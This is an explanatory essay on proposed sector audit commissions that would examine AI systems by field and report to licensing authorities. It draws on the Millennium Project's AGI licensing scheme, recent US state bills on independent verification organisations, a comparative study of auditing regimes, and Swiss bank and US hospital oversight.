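# Sector audit commissions for AI and their role in government licensing

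## What is a sector audit commission, and what would it have to do with licensing?

A sector audit commission is a proposed public body that would examine AI systems in one field, such as medicine, transport or finance, and report its findings to the government's licensing authority. The licensing authority would still decide which systems may be sold, and could grant, limit, suspend or withdraw a licence. No country has the whole arrangement, but most of its parts are long established. Governments already license medicines, aircraft and banks, and in many of these fields someone other than the maker carries out checks before the government gives its approval.

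In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company trains an AI tool on old chest X-rays to flag collapsed lungs and wants to sell it to hospitals. The company states that the tool is for adult patients in emergency departments, where it will move urgent images to the top of the radiologist's queue. It sends that statement, its own test results and a working copy of the tool to the medical audit commission. The commission runs the tool on images from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The tool misses 4 in 100 collapsed lungs on images from fixed machines and 15 in 100 on images from portable machines used at the bedside. The commission reports both figures, along with what its auditors learned about how the company handles complaints and software updates.

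The licensing authority reads the commission's finding of fifteen misses in 100 and judges whether that risk to patients is acceptable. In this design, the authority applies a statute in making that judgement and is accountable for the result. It might license the tool for fixed machines only, on condition that a radiologist still reads every image. A hospital could then buy the tool and use it within those limits. When its radiologists find missed cases, the hospital reports them and the commission re-examines the tool. The authority may then suspend the licence or, if the results are good, extend it to portable machines. A single central authority could do all of this for every field, but the sector design divides the work by field and assigns examination and licensing to different people.

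### Audit, certification, accreditation and licence

An audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria by someone other than the system's makers. The company's own tests of the X-ray tool therefore don't count as an audit, however careful they were. An audit produces findings, some of which may be bad, so a completed audit is not necessarily a pass.

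Certification is a statement by an assessor that something meets a standard. If a standard for diagnostic software allowed at most 5 misses in 100, an assessor could certify the X-ray tool for fixed machines but not portable ones. The certificate has legal force only if a law grants it. Otherwise, a hospital may treat it as a mark of quality or ignore it, and a rival company may sell an uncertified tool.

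Accreditation is official recognition that an auditing body is competent to audit. A private laboratory that runs test images for the commission might be accredited, but the X-ray tool itself could not be. An accredited laboratory can still misjudge a particular tool.

A licence is government permission required to sell or use a product, or to operate a firm. A company that sells the X-ray tool without a certificate may have a harder time finding customers, but selling it without a required licence is illegal.

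Licences also differ in what they cover. A product licence would apply to the X-ray tool, probably to one version of it, and the company would have to find out whether a retrained version still counts as the same product. A use licence would cover what the hospital does with the tool. The hospital might be allowed to use the software to sort the radiologist's queue but not to send patients home without a radiologist looking at their X-rays. A firm's licence, like a bank's, would depend on the company's records, staff and ability to recall a faulty version. Withdrawing it would take all the company's tools off the market at once, which is a heavy sanction and would cause problems for hospitals that rely on them.

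A model also differs from an application. The model is the trained network that turns an image into a score. The application is an AI system put to a particular use, and here it includes the model, the threshold score above which the tool raises a flag, the screen that shows the flag, and the instructions to staff. Raising the threshold makes the tool miss more collapsed lungs, even though the model stays the same. A commission for medicine would mostly audit applications, because a model has no field of use until someone applies it to one, and some models are used in many fields.

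### The Millennium Project's three tiers

The Millennium Project, a Washington think tank that connects futures researchers around the world, has a detailed scheme for tying AI licences to independent audits. The scheme concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Project defines as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act on its own to solve new problems at least as well as people do. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Project, outlined the core of the scheme in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023), a paper for the European Commission's research planners. Glenn assumes that "an AGI and its use" would need a licence and that the licence would require an audit.

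Glenn wanted continuous auditing, by software that stays connected to the AGI and evolves with it. An accountant can check a company's books once a year, but a system that keeps rewriting its own code may soon cease to be the system that passed. Glenn also asked, without answering, who should pay when a licensed system does damage. The candidates were the company that audited it, the agency that approved the licence, the programmer, the firm that sold or rented it out, and the user. The same question arises when a licensed hospital tool misses a collapsed lung, because an auditor whose work supported the licence helped put the tool into the hospital.

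The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) collects the views of 55 experts and public figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia on 22 questions. Some gave interviews and some wrote their answers. For others, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the Project used statements already online.

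The Project used these views to draw up 41 possible requirements for governing AGI, along with five models of global governance, and put them to a larger group in an online survey. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results. The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023 as a "Real-Time Delphi", a questionnaire in which participants can read one another's comments and revise their own answers as often as they like until the deadline. In all, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question.

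The scheme has three tiers and leaves out military systems:

- **Independent audit.** Before launch, the developer has to prove to an auditor that the system is safe and in line with recognised values.
- **National licence.** A government licenses the system on the basis of that audit. Authorised third parties later turn up unannounced to test whether it still meets the terms.
- **UN certification.** A United Nations agency for AGI certifies each country's licensing procedures.

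If such a scheme covered the X-ray tool, the UN agency would assess whether the country has a sound way of auditing and licensing such tools, without examining any X-rays itself. The top tier would therefore resemble accreditation, except that the agency would be assessing a government instead of a laboratory. The Project's wording is slightly inconsistent on this point, since one survey item refers to UN certification of "a national license", which suggests that the agency would judge each system.

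Participants scored the requirements, and the Project published the share who gave each one a 9 or a 10.

| Requirement | Share scoring it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| Developer proves safety in an initial audit, before UN certification of a national licence | 57% |
| Auditors check training material before a country grants a licence | 49% |
| Authorised third parties carry out unscheduled inspections and tests | 47% |
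| UN agency certifies national licensing procedures that include continuous audit | 44% |
| National AGI licensing procedures ("trust label") | 39% |
| Software inside the AGI allows continuous real-time auditing | 29% |

These are the opinions of a panel that the Project recruited through its own national branches and contacts, so the shares cannot represent experts in general, let alone the public. About 39 per cent of the panel came from Europe and 3 per cent from Africa. Of those who gave their gender, 76 per cent were men.

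The 39 per cent figure also does not show that a majority opposed licensing, because the count excludes scores of 8. One participant who called a group of requirements sound still gave two of them an 8, doubting that the UN could carry them out. The phrase "trust label" makes the result harder to interpret. A label that buyers may look for is a certificate, whereas a licence keeps unlicensed systems off the market, and a participant could easily want one without the other. The scores suggest that this panel favoured proof of safety more than any particular way of requiring it. This is a loose reading, because participants did not have to choose between the requirements and the Project spread them over several questions.

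The comments are in some ways more useful than the scores. One participant thought "safety" was too vague to prove and suggested starting with clear red lines, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves or advise terrorists on biological weapons. This objection matters because an audit, by definition, needs stated criteria. Another participant doubted that anyone could audit training data that may contain trillions of tokens, the word fragments from which language models learn. A third asked about continuous audits, "by whom? What organization is a truly impartial judge?"

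The survey report doesn't really answer that last question. It calls for independent audits and authorised third parties without settling who they would be. Irakli Beridze, who works on AI at the UN's crime and justice research institute, had come closest to an answer in the earlier round, when he told the Millennium Project that a new international organisation should certify, or in effect accredit, the auditing firms and their software. With sector audit commissions, a standing public body for each field does the auditing instead.

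The Millennium Project has continued to press for the two upper tiers. Its *Briefing Sheet on Governaning AGI* (2024) calls for a draft law to set up a national AGI licensing system in the United States, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology preparing simulations to test an AGI's safety before it gets a licence. In 2025 Glenn chaired a panel of experts for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel's four recommendations, listed in Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025), include an international system for certifying secure and trustworthy AGI, but only a feasibility study for a UN agency. That August the General Assembly itself took a more modest step, creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which is a licensing body. António Guterres praised both in the United Nations' *Secretary-General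 Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* (2025).

### Auditing uses, field by field

The arguments so far don't require separate commissions for medicine, transport and finance. Some of the reasons for dividing the work by field come from people the Project consulted.

Francesca Rossi, then IBM's global leader for AI ethics, argued that auditors should examine the use of an AI system and leave research and development alone. In an answer that the Millennium Project published, Rossi distinguishes audits of models from audits of the systems that companies build from one or more models and then deploy. Rossi thought that restricting research would hold back the work that finds remedies, including work on giving AI systems the right values. Model makers should still give the companies that build on their models a transparent account of each one,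 like the fact sheets IBM writes for its own. Under this approach, the commission would audit the X-ray tool as hospitals use it and read the fact sheet on the underlying model.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, also called for independent audits, but he wanted them to serve as grounds for restricting or prohibiting both the development and the deployment of systems with unacceptable risks. He cited the pharmaceutical, transport and nuclear industries as precedents. He and Rossi differ on where harm begins. An auditor who knows hospitals or banks is well placed to catch harm that begins when one of them puts a system to use. But if a system can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it, a commission that waits for applications will act too late. Relying on sector commissions means assuming, with Rossi, that harm begins with use, at least for most AI products.

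Vint Cerf of Google said that a mistake by a medical AI matters more than one by an entertainment AI, which is a reason to treat fields differently. One of the survey's participants similarly wanted stricter rules for the parts of society that could suffer the most damage. Two others, commenting on a proposal for decentralised AGI that nobody owns, said that regulation should apply to applications rather than to the technology.

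Only one comment in the Millennium Project's survey report uses the phrase "sector-by-sector". The commenter argued that trade blocs and military alliances have far more leverage over AI research than single countries do, and that industries help to write the rules of trade blocs, so a sector-by-sector approach is more likely to achieve broad compliance. But the same person opposed compulsory registration, arguing that it drives developers into hiding. They preferred to reward developers who volunteer for monitoring with early access to the best chips, which is close to the opposite of requiring companies to hold a licence before they sell.

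The participant who wrote about medicines gave the fullest description of audit and licence working together. They thought the pharmaceutical sector has the only model of technology governance that "works". The producer has to run experiments on the effects of its product and report the results, and may sell the product on that basis. Licensing agencies then monitor the product in use and can revoke the licence if unwanted effects appear. Strict conditions of use determine how producer and user share responsibility for damage. This covers most of the X-ray tool's path, including the part after the sale, but the producer runs the experiments and the comment doesn't mention an independent auditor who repeats or checks them. Another participant admired civil aviation, where each country licenses and inspects under its own rules and the UN coordinates.

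These are good suggestions, but each is a single comment from a survey with 229 respondents. None of them proposes sector commissions, and neither of the study's two reports contains such a proposal. The closest institutional idea was a participant's suggestion for a UN agency made up of "subject committees", but these covered subjects such as ethics, data, security and training, with none for medicine or finance. Glenn had asked in the 2023 paper whether a trial of international governance might begin with a single focus, such as health or climate change, and then apply its lessons to AI as a whole. Yudong Yang of the Alibaba Research Institute replied in the first round that such trials could be valuable, but warned that lessons from one area might not transfer to AGI, which will affect many industries at once.

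Glenn (2025) turned the study into a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, which recommends how to create, license, use and govern AGI. The publisher's description does not mention commissions for separate fields, so the sector audit commission is best understood as a combination of existing ideas. The licence that depends on an independent audit comes from the Millennium Project's scheme. The idea of monitoring a product after its sale, and withdrawing the licence if necessary, comes from medicines regulation. The division by field follows the way many governments already regulate.

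These parts were not designed to work together. The Project counts software that diagnoses illness as "narrow" AI, so its proposed licences would not cover the X-ray tool, and 49 per cent of its panel gave a 9 or 10 to keeping the governance of AGI clearly distinct from that of narrow AI. Only some of the reasoning applies as strongly to narrower products. Glenn's argument for continuous auditing depends on the system rewriting itself. An X-ray tool whose model stays fixed between releases does not do this, so a fresh audit at each release might be enough for the software. But the hospital buys new scanners and sees different patients, so a tool that missed 4 collapsed lungs in 100 when it was audited may miss more two years later, even if its code has not changed.

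## Who would sit on a commission, and what would it examine?

To retest an X-ray tool two years after its first audit, auditors need access to the hospital, its recent images and the company's complaint records. A hospital might allow this out of goodwill, but a company that expects a bad result has good reason to refuse. A commission would therefore need a statute that defines its field, grants its powers, settles who appoints and pays its members, and sets out what the licensing authority must do with its reports.

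California nearly created a single AI commission for all fields in 2026. A June draft of Senate Bill 813 proposed a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write standards for private AI auditors. The commission would not have audited or licensed AI products itself, and legislators dropped it before the bill became law. The draft is still useful because supporters and opponents had to argue about the commission's seats, terms and powers in some detail.

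The California Chamber of Commerce, whose objections appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), complained that the commission's legal force was unclear. Its standards might be only advice, or they might be a condition for complying with other laws. The Chamber also could not tell whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, with public notice, comments and court review. A commission whose findings help to decide licences would face a stronger version of this complaint, since a company that loses its licence is likely to sue.

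### Where one field ends and another begins

The easiest way to divide sectors among commissions is to follow the boundaries of existing regulators, because companies already know them and the licensing authority may already have staff for each field. AI applications don't always fit these boundaries. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that shortlists applicants for nursing jobs. If sectors are defined by where a tool is used, it belongs to the commission for medicine, whose auditors know about scans and diagnoses. Defining sectors by the decision a tool affects seems better, because the tool would then go to a commission for recruitment, whose auditors know how hiring goes wrong. A statute would have to settle which rule applies and name a lead commission for products that affect two kinds of decision.

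Commissions could also be divided by type of harm. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, has promoted private assessors who would each certify companies in one risk area. The example in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) is children's safety, which is a concern in schools, games and chatbots. Such an assessor would know a lot about children but perhaps little about any one industry.

### Members, money and powers

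The California draft proposed a commission with seven members. The Governor would have appointed five: two from businesses that develop or deploy AI (one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer), an academic who studies AI safety, a member of civil society and a representative of workers. The Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board, or people they designated, would have filled the other two seats. Members could have served more than one four-year term.

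No seat was set aside for a doctor, a banker or a transport engineer. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and everything else to judge the technical standards of each. It pointed instead to established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists. Its objection is also a fairly good argument for a separate commission for each sector, though the Chamber did not draw that conclusion.

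A commission for medicine might consist of two clinicians, a statistician, two machine-learning engineers and two patients. The engineers would know how a software update can change a tool's results, but they would need a radiologist to tell them which missed cases would have killed someone. A patient might think to ask what happens to people whose images the tool puts at the back of the queue. Industry seats are harder to justify than they were in California, where the commission would only have written general standards. A sector audit commission would report on particular products, so a member employed by an AI company would be judging their employer's products or a rival's.

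Encode, an advocacy group, would back the California draft only if the legislature shared the power to appoint members, so that no single branch could dominate. The bill's author agreed to give one appointment to the Speaker of the Assembly and one to the Senate Rules Committee. Members who want a second term also have a reason to please whoever grants it. A single longer term would remove that reason. If members could be dismissed only for stated causes, such as a hidden conflict of interest, it would be harder for a government to fire them over an unwelcome finding.

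*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends funding from a mix of public money and industry fees. Anthropic, the AI company, has proposed that the government either fund evaluators itself or arrange pooled funding for them, so that they stay financially independent of any single developer. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year to enrol AI auditors and take complaints about them, excluding the cost of any audits, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

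An Illinois law of 2026 entitles auditors of the largest AI developers to all the materials they reasonably need. A draft federal bill from the same year would add access to staff and to unredacted records. Both concern developers, but a sector commission would need similar access to the organizations that use AI. If a tool begins to miss collapsed lungs, for example, the evidence is in the hospital that uses it.

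### Inspectorate, appointing board or market

A commission could act as a public inspectorate and employ its own auditors, who would design the tests, run them on the X-ray tool and write the report. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as potentially the most independent auditors, because the company under audit neither chooses nor pays them. Public bodies are also the best placed to hold sensitive evidence. However, they hire slowly and face political pressure, and some of their staff hope to work in the industry later.

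A smaller commission could appoint private auditors. When the X-ray company applied, the commission would assign the work to an accredited laboratory, which would report to the commission, not to the company. This would let the commission draw on a wider range of skills, but tendering takes time. The laboratory may also have a conflict of interest if it sells consulting services to the same company.

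The remaining form is a market in which licensed private auditors compete for clients. Each company picks an auditor from an approved list and pays the bill. Such a market can grow quickly when many products need checking. But auditors may go easy on clients to win repeat business, and there is good evidence that being paid by clients biases them.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the most ambitious version of this form in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of missed collapsed lungs, and licenses private regulators to achieve it with their own rules and tests. The government requires every company in the field to buy the services of one of these regulators, and companies can switch. If a regulator's clients miss too many collapsed lungs, the government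 can withdraw the regulator's licence. Competition is meant to produce cheaper and cleverer ways of checking than civil servants would devise. The government must be able to measure the outcome itself, or it will not notice when regulators compete by being lenient.

### Independent verification organisations in US law

American legislators have taken up parts of this idea under the name "independent verification organisation", or IVO. The California bill became steadily more modest over successive drafts, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In an early version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version added the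 commission, and the presumption disappeared.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The act does not require anyone to hire an IVO to develop or use AI. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (MLex, 2026).

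Unlike California, which will have state-designated auditors that nobody has to use, Illinois will make audits compulsory without a comparable scheme for designating the auditors. Its law, SB 315, requires the largest AI developers to hire their own independent auditors every year, under a general instruction to follow accepted auditing standards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for this requirement.

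The Virginia General Assembly has only ordered a study, due on 1 November 2026, of whether the state should have a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and, if so, whether it could license them. Members of the US House of Representatives released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 that would combine compulsory audits with a federal licence for IVOs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). A federal centre would license the IVOs, review their findings and refer problems to the Attorney General or another agency with authority over the matter. These referrals resemble a commission's reports to a licensing authority. Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, helped introduce a bipartisan bill in July, but Congress has passed neither the draft nor the bill.

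Any licensing, designation or registration under these measures applies to the auditor. None of them makes an audit a condition of a licence to sell an AI product, or divides the work among commissions for separate fields. They may still help create the supply of auditors that either arrangement would need. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, Californian business groups described the existing supply as "virtually non-existent".

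### Developing the test, collecting evidence, judging it

Stein and colleagues divide every audit into the same three steps, and different people can carry out each.

Auditors first develop the test. For the X-ray tool, they decide which hospitals should supply images, how many images should come from portable machines, and which groups of patients to report separately. They also decide how to establish whether a patient had a collapsed lung, which might be by a later CT scan or the agreement of three radiologists. These choices can determine the result before the test is run. A test with few portable images would have hidden the tool's worst weakness, which is a reason for the commission to design the test even when it hires others to run it.

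To collect the evidence, auditors run the images through the tool, record every flag and every miss, interview staff and gather documents. Getting hospital images into a form that the tool accepts can take a good deal of engineering. The company will usually have to help, but auditors should keep the images secret from it, because a company that obtains them can train the tool's next version on them and pass without having improved it.

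The auditors judge the evidence last. They decide whether the misses reflect a real weakness or bad luck in a small sample, whether to test again, and what to put in the report. These are still judgements about the facts, and the licensing authority decides whether the public should bear the risk.

### Governance, security and the model

An audit can examine the company's management, its defences or the AI model. A governance audit examines management, mostly through documents and interviews. Auditors look at how the company identifies risks, who can stop a release, where the training data came from and how complaints reach the engineers. The Illinois audits are largely of this kind. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes them as checks on whether developers follow their own published safety frameworks. The auditor must describe any material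 departures, assess internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the report. Such an audit can catch a company that departs from its framework, but it is weak evidence that the framework was strict enough.

A security audit tests whether outsiders could steal the model, alter it or access the data. Auditors may try to break in. For the X-ray tool, they would check whether an intruder in the hospital's network could switch off the flags without anyone noticing.

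A model audit tests what the system does. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or images with known answers. In adversarial testing, auditors look for inputs that make the system fail. They can also study its effects on people, for instance by observing whether radiologists become less careful with images that an AI tool has not flagged. An audit commission for medicine would need to study these effects, since patients depend on the radiologist and the tool together.

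How much auditors can learn depends on their access. With black-box access, they send in images and see only whether the tool raises a flag. With white-box access, they can examine the trained network itself. Gray-box access is in between and might let them see the numerical score behind each flag or some of the network's internal signals.

Suppose the tool has learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It will do well on images of patients already being treated and badly on those who still need help. Auditors with black-box access can discover this by testing images without drains, if they think to do so. With white-box access, they can trace which parts of an image most affect the score, and may notice the drain even if they did not suspect it. They also need documents and records of use, because they cannot learn from the network how the hospital responds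 to a flag. Companies worry about their secrets when outsiders look inside a model, although a few AI developers now let independent evaluators work on their premises.

### Nine auditing regimes compared

Stein and colleagues compared nine existing regimes to find out when governments do the auditing themselves. Eight are American, and the ninth is the European Union's system for large online platforms. They scored each regime on seven conditions, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and recorded how much public bodies took part in the three audit steps.

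Four of the conditions make up what Stein and colleagues call criticality: uncertainty about the risks, harm to third parties, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information that auditors see. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the necessary skills, and public attention. The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. Stein and colleagues assumed an advanced AI industry in which two firms hold 25 per cent each and four hold 12.5 per cent each. That gives 2 × 625 + 4 × 156.25, or 1,875, which counts as high, compared with 191 for American makers of medical equipment.

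| Regime | Average score | Audit steps involving the public body | Its audit staff | Staff scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 3 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 | 3 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 3 | 1,200 (all devices) | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | 3 | 50 | – |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | 2 | – | – |
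| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 1 | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | 1 | 30 | under 30 |
| Annual accounts of public companies | 1.43 | 1 | under 30 | under 30 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | 1 | under 30 | under 30 |

Public involvement rises with the score. Stein and colleagues argue that independence is worth its drawbacks when mistakes are dangerous and hard to detect, and that a slow public body can cope if there are only a few firms to audit. Private laboratories do most of the testing when there are thousands of products and the tests are routine, as with radio devices. In several regimes, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies learned from years of access, wrote standard procedures and later passed some of the auditing to private firms. A new commission might do the same, beginning as an inspectorate and appointing outside auditors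 once it knows what a good audit looks like.

Stein and colleagues recommend dividing audits of advanced AI, by which they mean the most capable general-purpose models, between public and private bodies. Public bodies or experts they appoint should carry out tests that concern critical risks, require gray-box or white-box access, or reveal sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box benchmarks. The supervisor would accredit these firms, set quality standards and penalise bad work. A company should choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

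The staffing estimates are much rougher. The researchers divided each regulator's audit staff by its industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by the $25 billion that American generative AI earned in 2024. Aviation has about 29 auditors per $1 billion of revenue, which would mean roughly 720 auditors for AI. They conclude from such figures that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of auditors for advanced AI. But the nuclear figure uses revenue from nuclear cybersecurity alone, a market of well under $1 billion, while the medical figure uses revenue from the whole device industry. AI revenue has also grown enormously since 2024, and auditing work does not necessarily grow in proportion to revenue.

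A second estimate, from 11 specialists at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits, was based on the tasks involved. Looking one to three years ahead, and assuming the risks proved serious, they thought automated benchmarks would take one to three people a week per model. Adversarial testing by experts on subjects such as biological weapons would take 10 to 100 people a month. The wider second range probably better reflects how uncertain the staffing needs were.

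Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not measure whether the audits worked. They describe who audits under which conditions, and assume that a regime performs well when its auditors suit those conditions. With only nine cases, they could not show that the conditions caused the arrangements, and they concede that their cut-off points are somewhat arbitrary. These cut-offs can make a large difference. On third-party harm, for example, medical software is scored high and online platforms low, although both have the same entry for the severity and likelihood of an accident. If medical software were also scored low, its average would fall to 2.00, the same as that of the platforms.

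### Two commissions, for diagnosis and for recruitment

The study excludes product audits, so its reasoning applies to sector commissions only by inference. It still gives a sensible way to think about how two commissions might differ.

In medical diagnosis, a mistake by an AI tool can kill a patient who had no say in buying it. Verification is expensive, because each test image needs a confirmed diagnosis and a laboratory result may not hold in a busy ward. These risks and costs point towards a public inspectorate that designs the tests, controls the evidence and writes the findings. With many manufacturers to cover, the inspectorate would probably hire laboratories for routine benchmarks and keep white-box work and hospital studies for itself. Most of its staff would be technical specialists, who make up more than 70 per cent of the US Food and Drug Administration's audit teams. Britain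 already has a national commission on AI in health care, but its job is to advise the medicines regulator on rules.

Recruitment tools can do serious harm by depriving people of work, but a wrongly rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere. Some of the testing is cheap, because an auditor with black-box access can send in thousands of invented CVs, change only the name or age, and count how many the tool shortlists. If it picks 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women with matching qualifications, the auditor has found a problem without looking inside the model. A public inspectorate also could not visit every employer, because there are far too many and each has its own settings.

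A public board that appoints accredited private auditors would suit hiring better. It would need employment lawyers, occupational psychologists, statisticians, engineers, and people who have applied for jobs with a disability or a gap in their work history. Its staff could be small and spend much of their time checking the auditors and repeating a sample of their tests. The board should design the tests and judge the results itself, because people disagree about which differences between groups are unfair and nobody can observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. For the same reasons, letting employers choose their own auditors would be unwise for now.

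This arrangement depends on the market staying fragmented. If most large employers used the same shortlisting model, an applicant it wrongly rejected might be turned down by all of them. The harm would be greater and there would be fewer models to audit, so by Stein and colleagues' reasoning the board should then start testing those models itself.

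## How would an audit finding lead to a licence being granted, limited or withdrawn?

Suppose the board for recruitment finds that a shortlisting model rejects qualified women far more often than equally qualified men. The report changes nothing for job applicants until the licensing authority acts on it, which it may not want to do. The statute therefore has to specify how much weight a finding carries. It could treat findings as advice that officials may ignore, a presumption that they must rebut with reasons, a test that every product must pass to be licensed, or the licensing decision itself. Each successive option shifts more power from officials to auditors, along with some of the blame for mistakes.

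### When officials can overrule the auditors

When the link between audit and licence is weakest, the report is only advice. The commission for medicine could find that the X-ray tool misses 15 in 100 collapsed lungs on portable machines, and the authority could still license it for those machines. The authority would then be responsible for what happens to patients, and the commission only for the accuracy of its findings. A company refused a licence would appeal the authority's decision to a court or tribunal. It probably couldn't appeal the report separately, because advice alone doesn't change anyone's legal position. The authority can overrule the commission without the public knowing, so the law should at least require the commission to publish its findings.

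In Switzerland, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) authorises banks and relies on private audit firms for much of the work of examining them. According to FINMA, the bank commissions the audit, the firm carries it out to FINMA's specifications, and FINMA receives a standardised report. The firm also sends FINMA a yearly analysis of the bank's risks, which helps determine how often and how deeply the firm examines each area. FINMA has more say over the audit plan at the largest banks, according to its *Auditing of banks and securities firms*. Small banks with no heightened risks or significant weaknesses can apply to reduce on-site audits to once every two or three years.

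FINMA can appoint its own investigator, called a mandatary, at the bank's expense instead of relying only on the audit firm. It awarded 48 mandates in 2025, up from 30 the year before, though mandataries also include liquidators and people who investigate unauthorised businesses. FINMA can also complain about a poor audit to the Federal Audit Oversight Authority (FAOA), which licenses audit firms and inspects their work. The FAOA received 15 notifications from FINMA in 2025, looked into 12 of them and recorded 16 findings (FAOA, 2026).

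In its routine inspections that year, the FAOA reviewed 34 files from audits of banks, insurers and other financial institutions. It found 69 per cent of the files from the five largest audit firms free of faults, but only one of the eight from smaller firms. The most common shortcomings were weak evidence and poor reporting, which matter because the regulator often has to base its decision on the report.

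A correct finding can still achieve little. Credit Suisse came close to insolvency in March 2023, and its rival UBS took it over in an emergency deal. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had identified weaknesses in the bank's organisation, capital, liquidity and emergency planning, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Government handling of the CS crisis* (2024). The inquiry questioned whether FINMA's tools for dealing with them were effective. It attributed the crisis to the bank's management and, according to the Swiss Parliament (2024), found no misconduct by the authorities that caused the collapse.

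The Swiss government has since proposed to let FINMA intervene earlier, fine banks and impose penalties that increase until a bank complies. The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) opened these measures to consultation until 19 November 2026. Plans from June 2025, summarised by the FAOA, would also let FINMA choose whether to audit a matter itself or delegate the audit to a firm. An AI licensing authority would need a similar range of measures, because an official whose only sanction is to withdraw a licence may hesitate to use it over a moderately bad report.

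A presumption would give the finding more force, because the authority would have to follow the commission unless it gave written reasons, with evidence, for doing something else. This presumption would bind officials, whereas the one in an early draft of California's SB 813 would have bound courts. For example, if some hospitals have no radiologist on duty at night, officials might argue that a tool which misses 15 in 100 collapsed lungs still gets more patients treated in time than a queue in order of arrival, but they would have to produce figures to show it.

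The authority would still issue the licence and be accountable for it. But an official who followed a mistaken finding would have a reasonable excuse, since the law would have required them to follow it unless they had good reason not to. The commission would therefore also have to answer for careless work, perhaps to a legislative committee. On appeal, a tribunal could examine the authority's reasons for departing from a finding and send the decision back if those reasons were poor. Patients' groups should be able to appeal as well as companies, because a company that got the licence it wanted would have no reason to appeal.

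Officials might rarely disagree with the commission under this rule, simply because agreeing takes less work. One remedy is to make the authority explain itself whenever it is more lenient than the commission, but let it be stricter without special justification. That would suit diagnostic tools better than recruitment tools, because over-strictness in recruitment protects fewer lives and keeps out tools that may be fairer than the managers they replace.

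### When the auditors decide

A law could make passing the audit necessary but not sufficient for a licence. The X-ray company could not get a licence until its tool passed the commission's audit, and the authority could still refuse, for example if the company had no way to recall a faulty version. A product would need approval from both bodies, so a disagreement would always end in refusal. The Millennium Project's scheme, in which a licence requires an audit, comes closest to this form.

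If a harmful tool is licensed, the commission is responsible for the faults it missed and the authority for its decision to license. Each will be tempted to blame the other. A company that wrongly fails the audit is in a more awkward position, because the authority has no power to help it and the commission can reply that it only reported what it found. The company needs a way to challenge the finding itself before a panel that has technical members and can order a new audit by different people. An appeal against the authority's own refusal could go to an ordinary tribunal.

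Under the strongest link between audit and licence, passing the audit gives a company the right to operate. The auditor in effect becomes the licensing body and shares responsibility for mistakes with whoever approved it. Companies would appeal directly against the audit result, so the auditor would have to offer hearings and written reasons, as a public authority does. An authority that disagreed with a pass could not refuse the licence, but only withdraw it afterwards or stop recognising the auditor. Aviation regulators also delegate parts of their work, though under their own rules.

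Most American hospitals qualify for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, in nearly this way. A hospital has to meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare will pay it. It can ask state surveyors to inspect it or pay a private accreditor whose programme the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has approved. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS treats it as meeting the federal conditions and gives it "deemed status". In the 2021 fiscal year, 82 per cent of participating hospitals took the accreditation route, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). Deemed status lets a hospital qualify for Medicare payments, but its licence to operate comes from its state.

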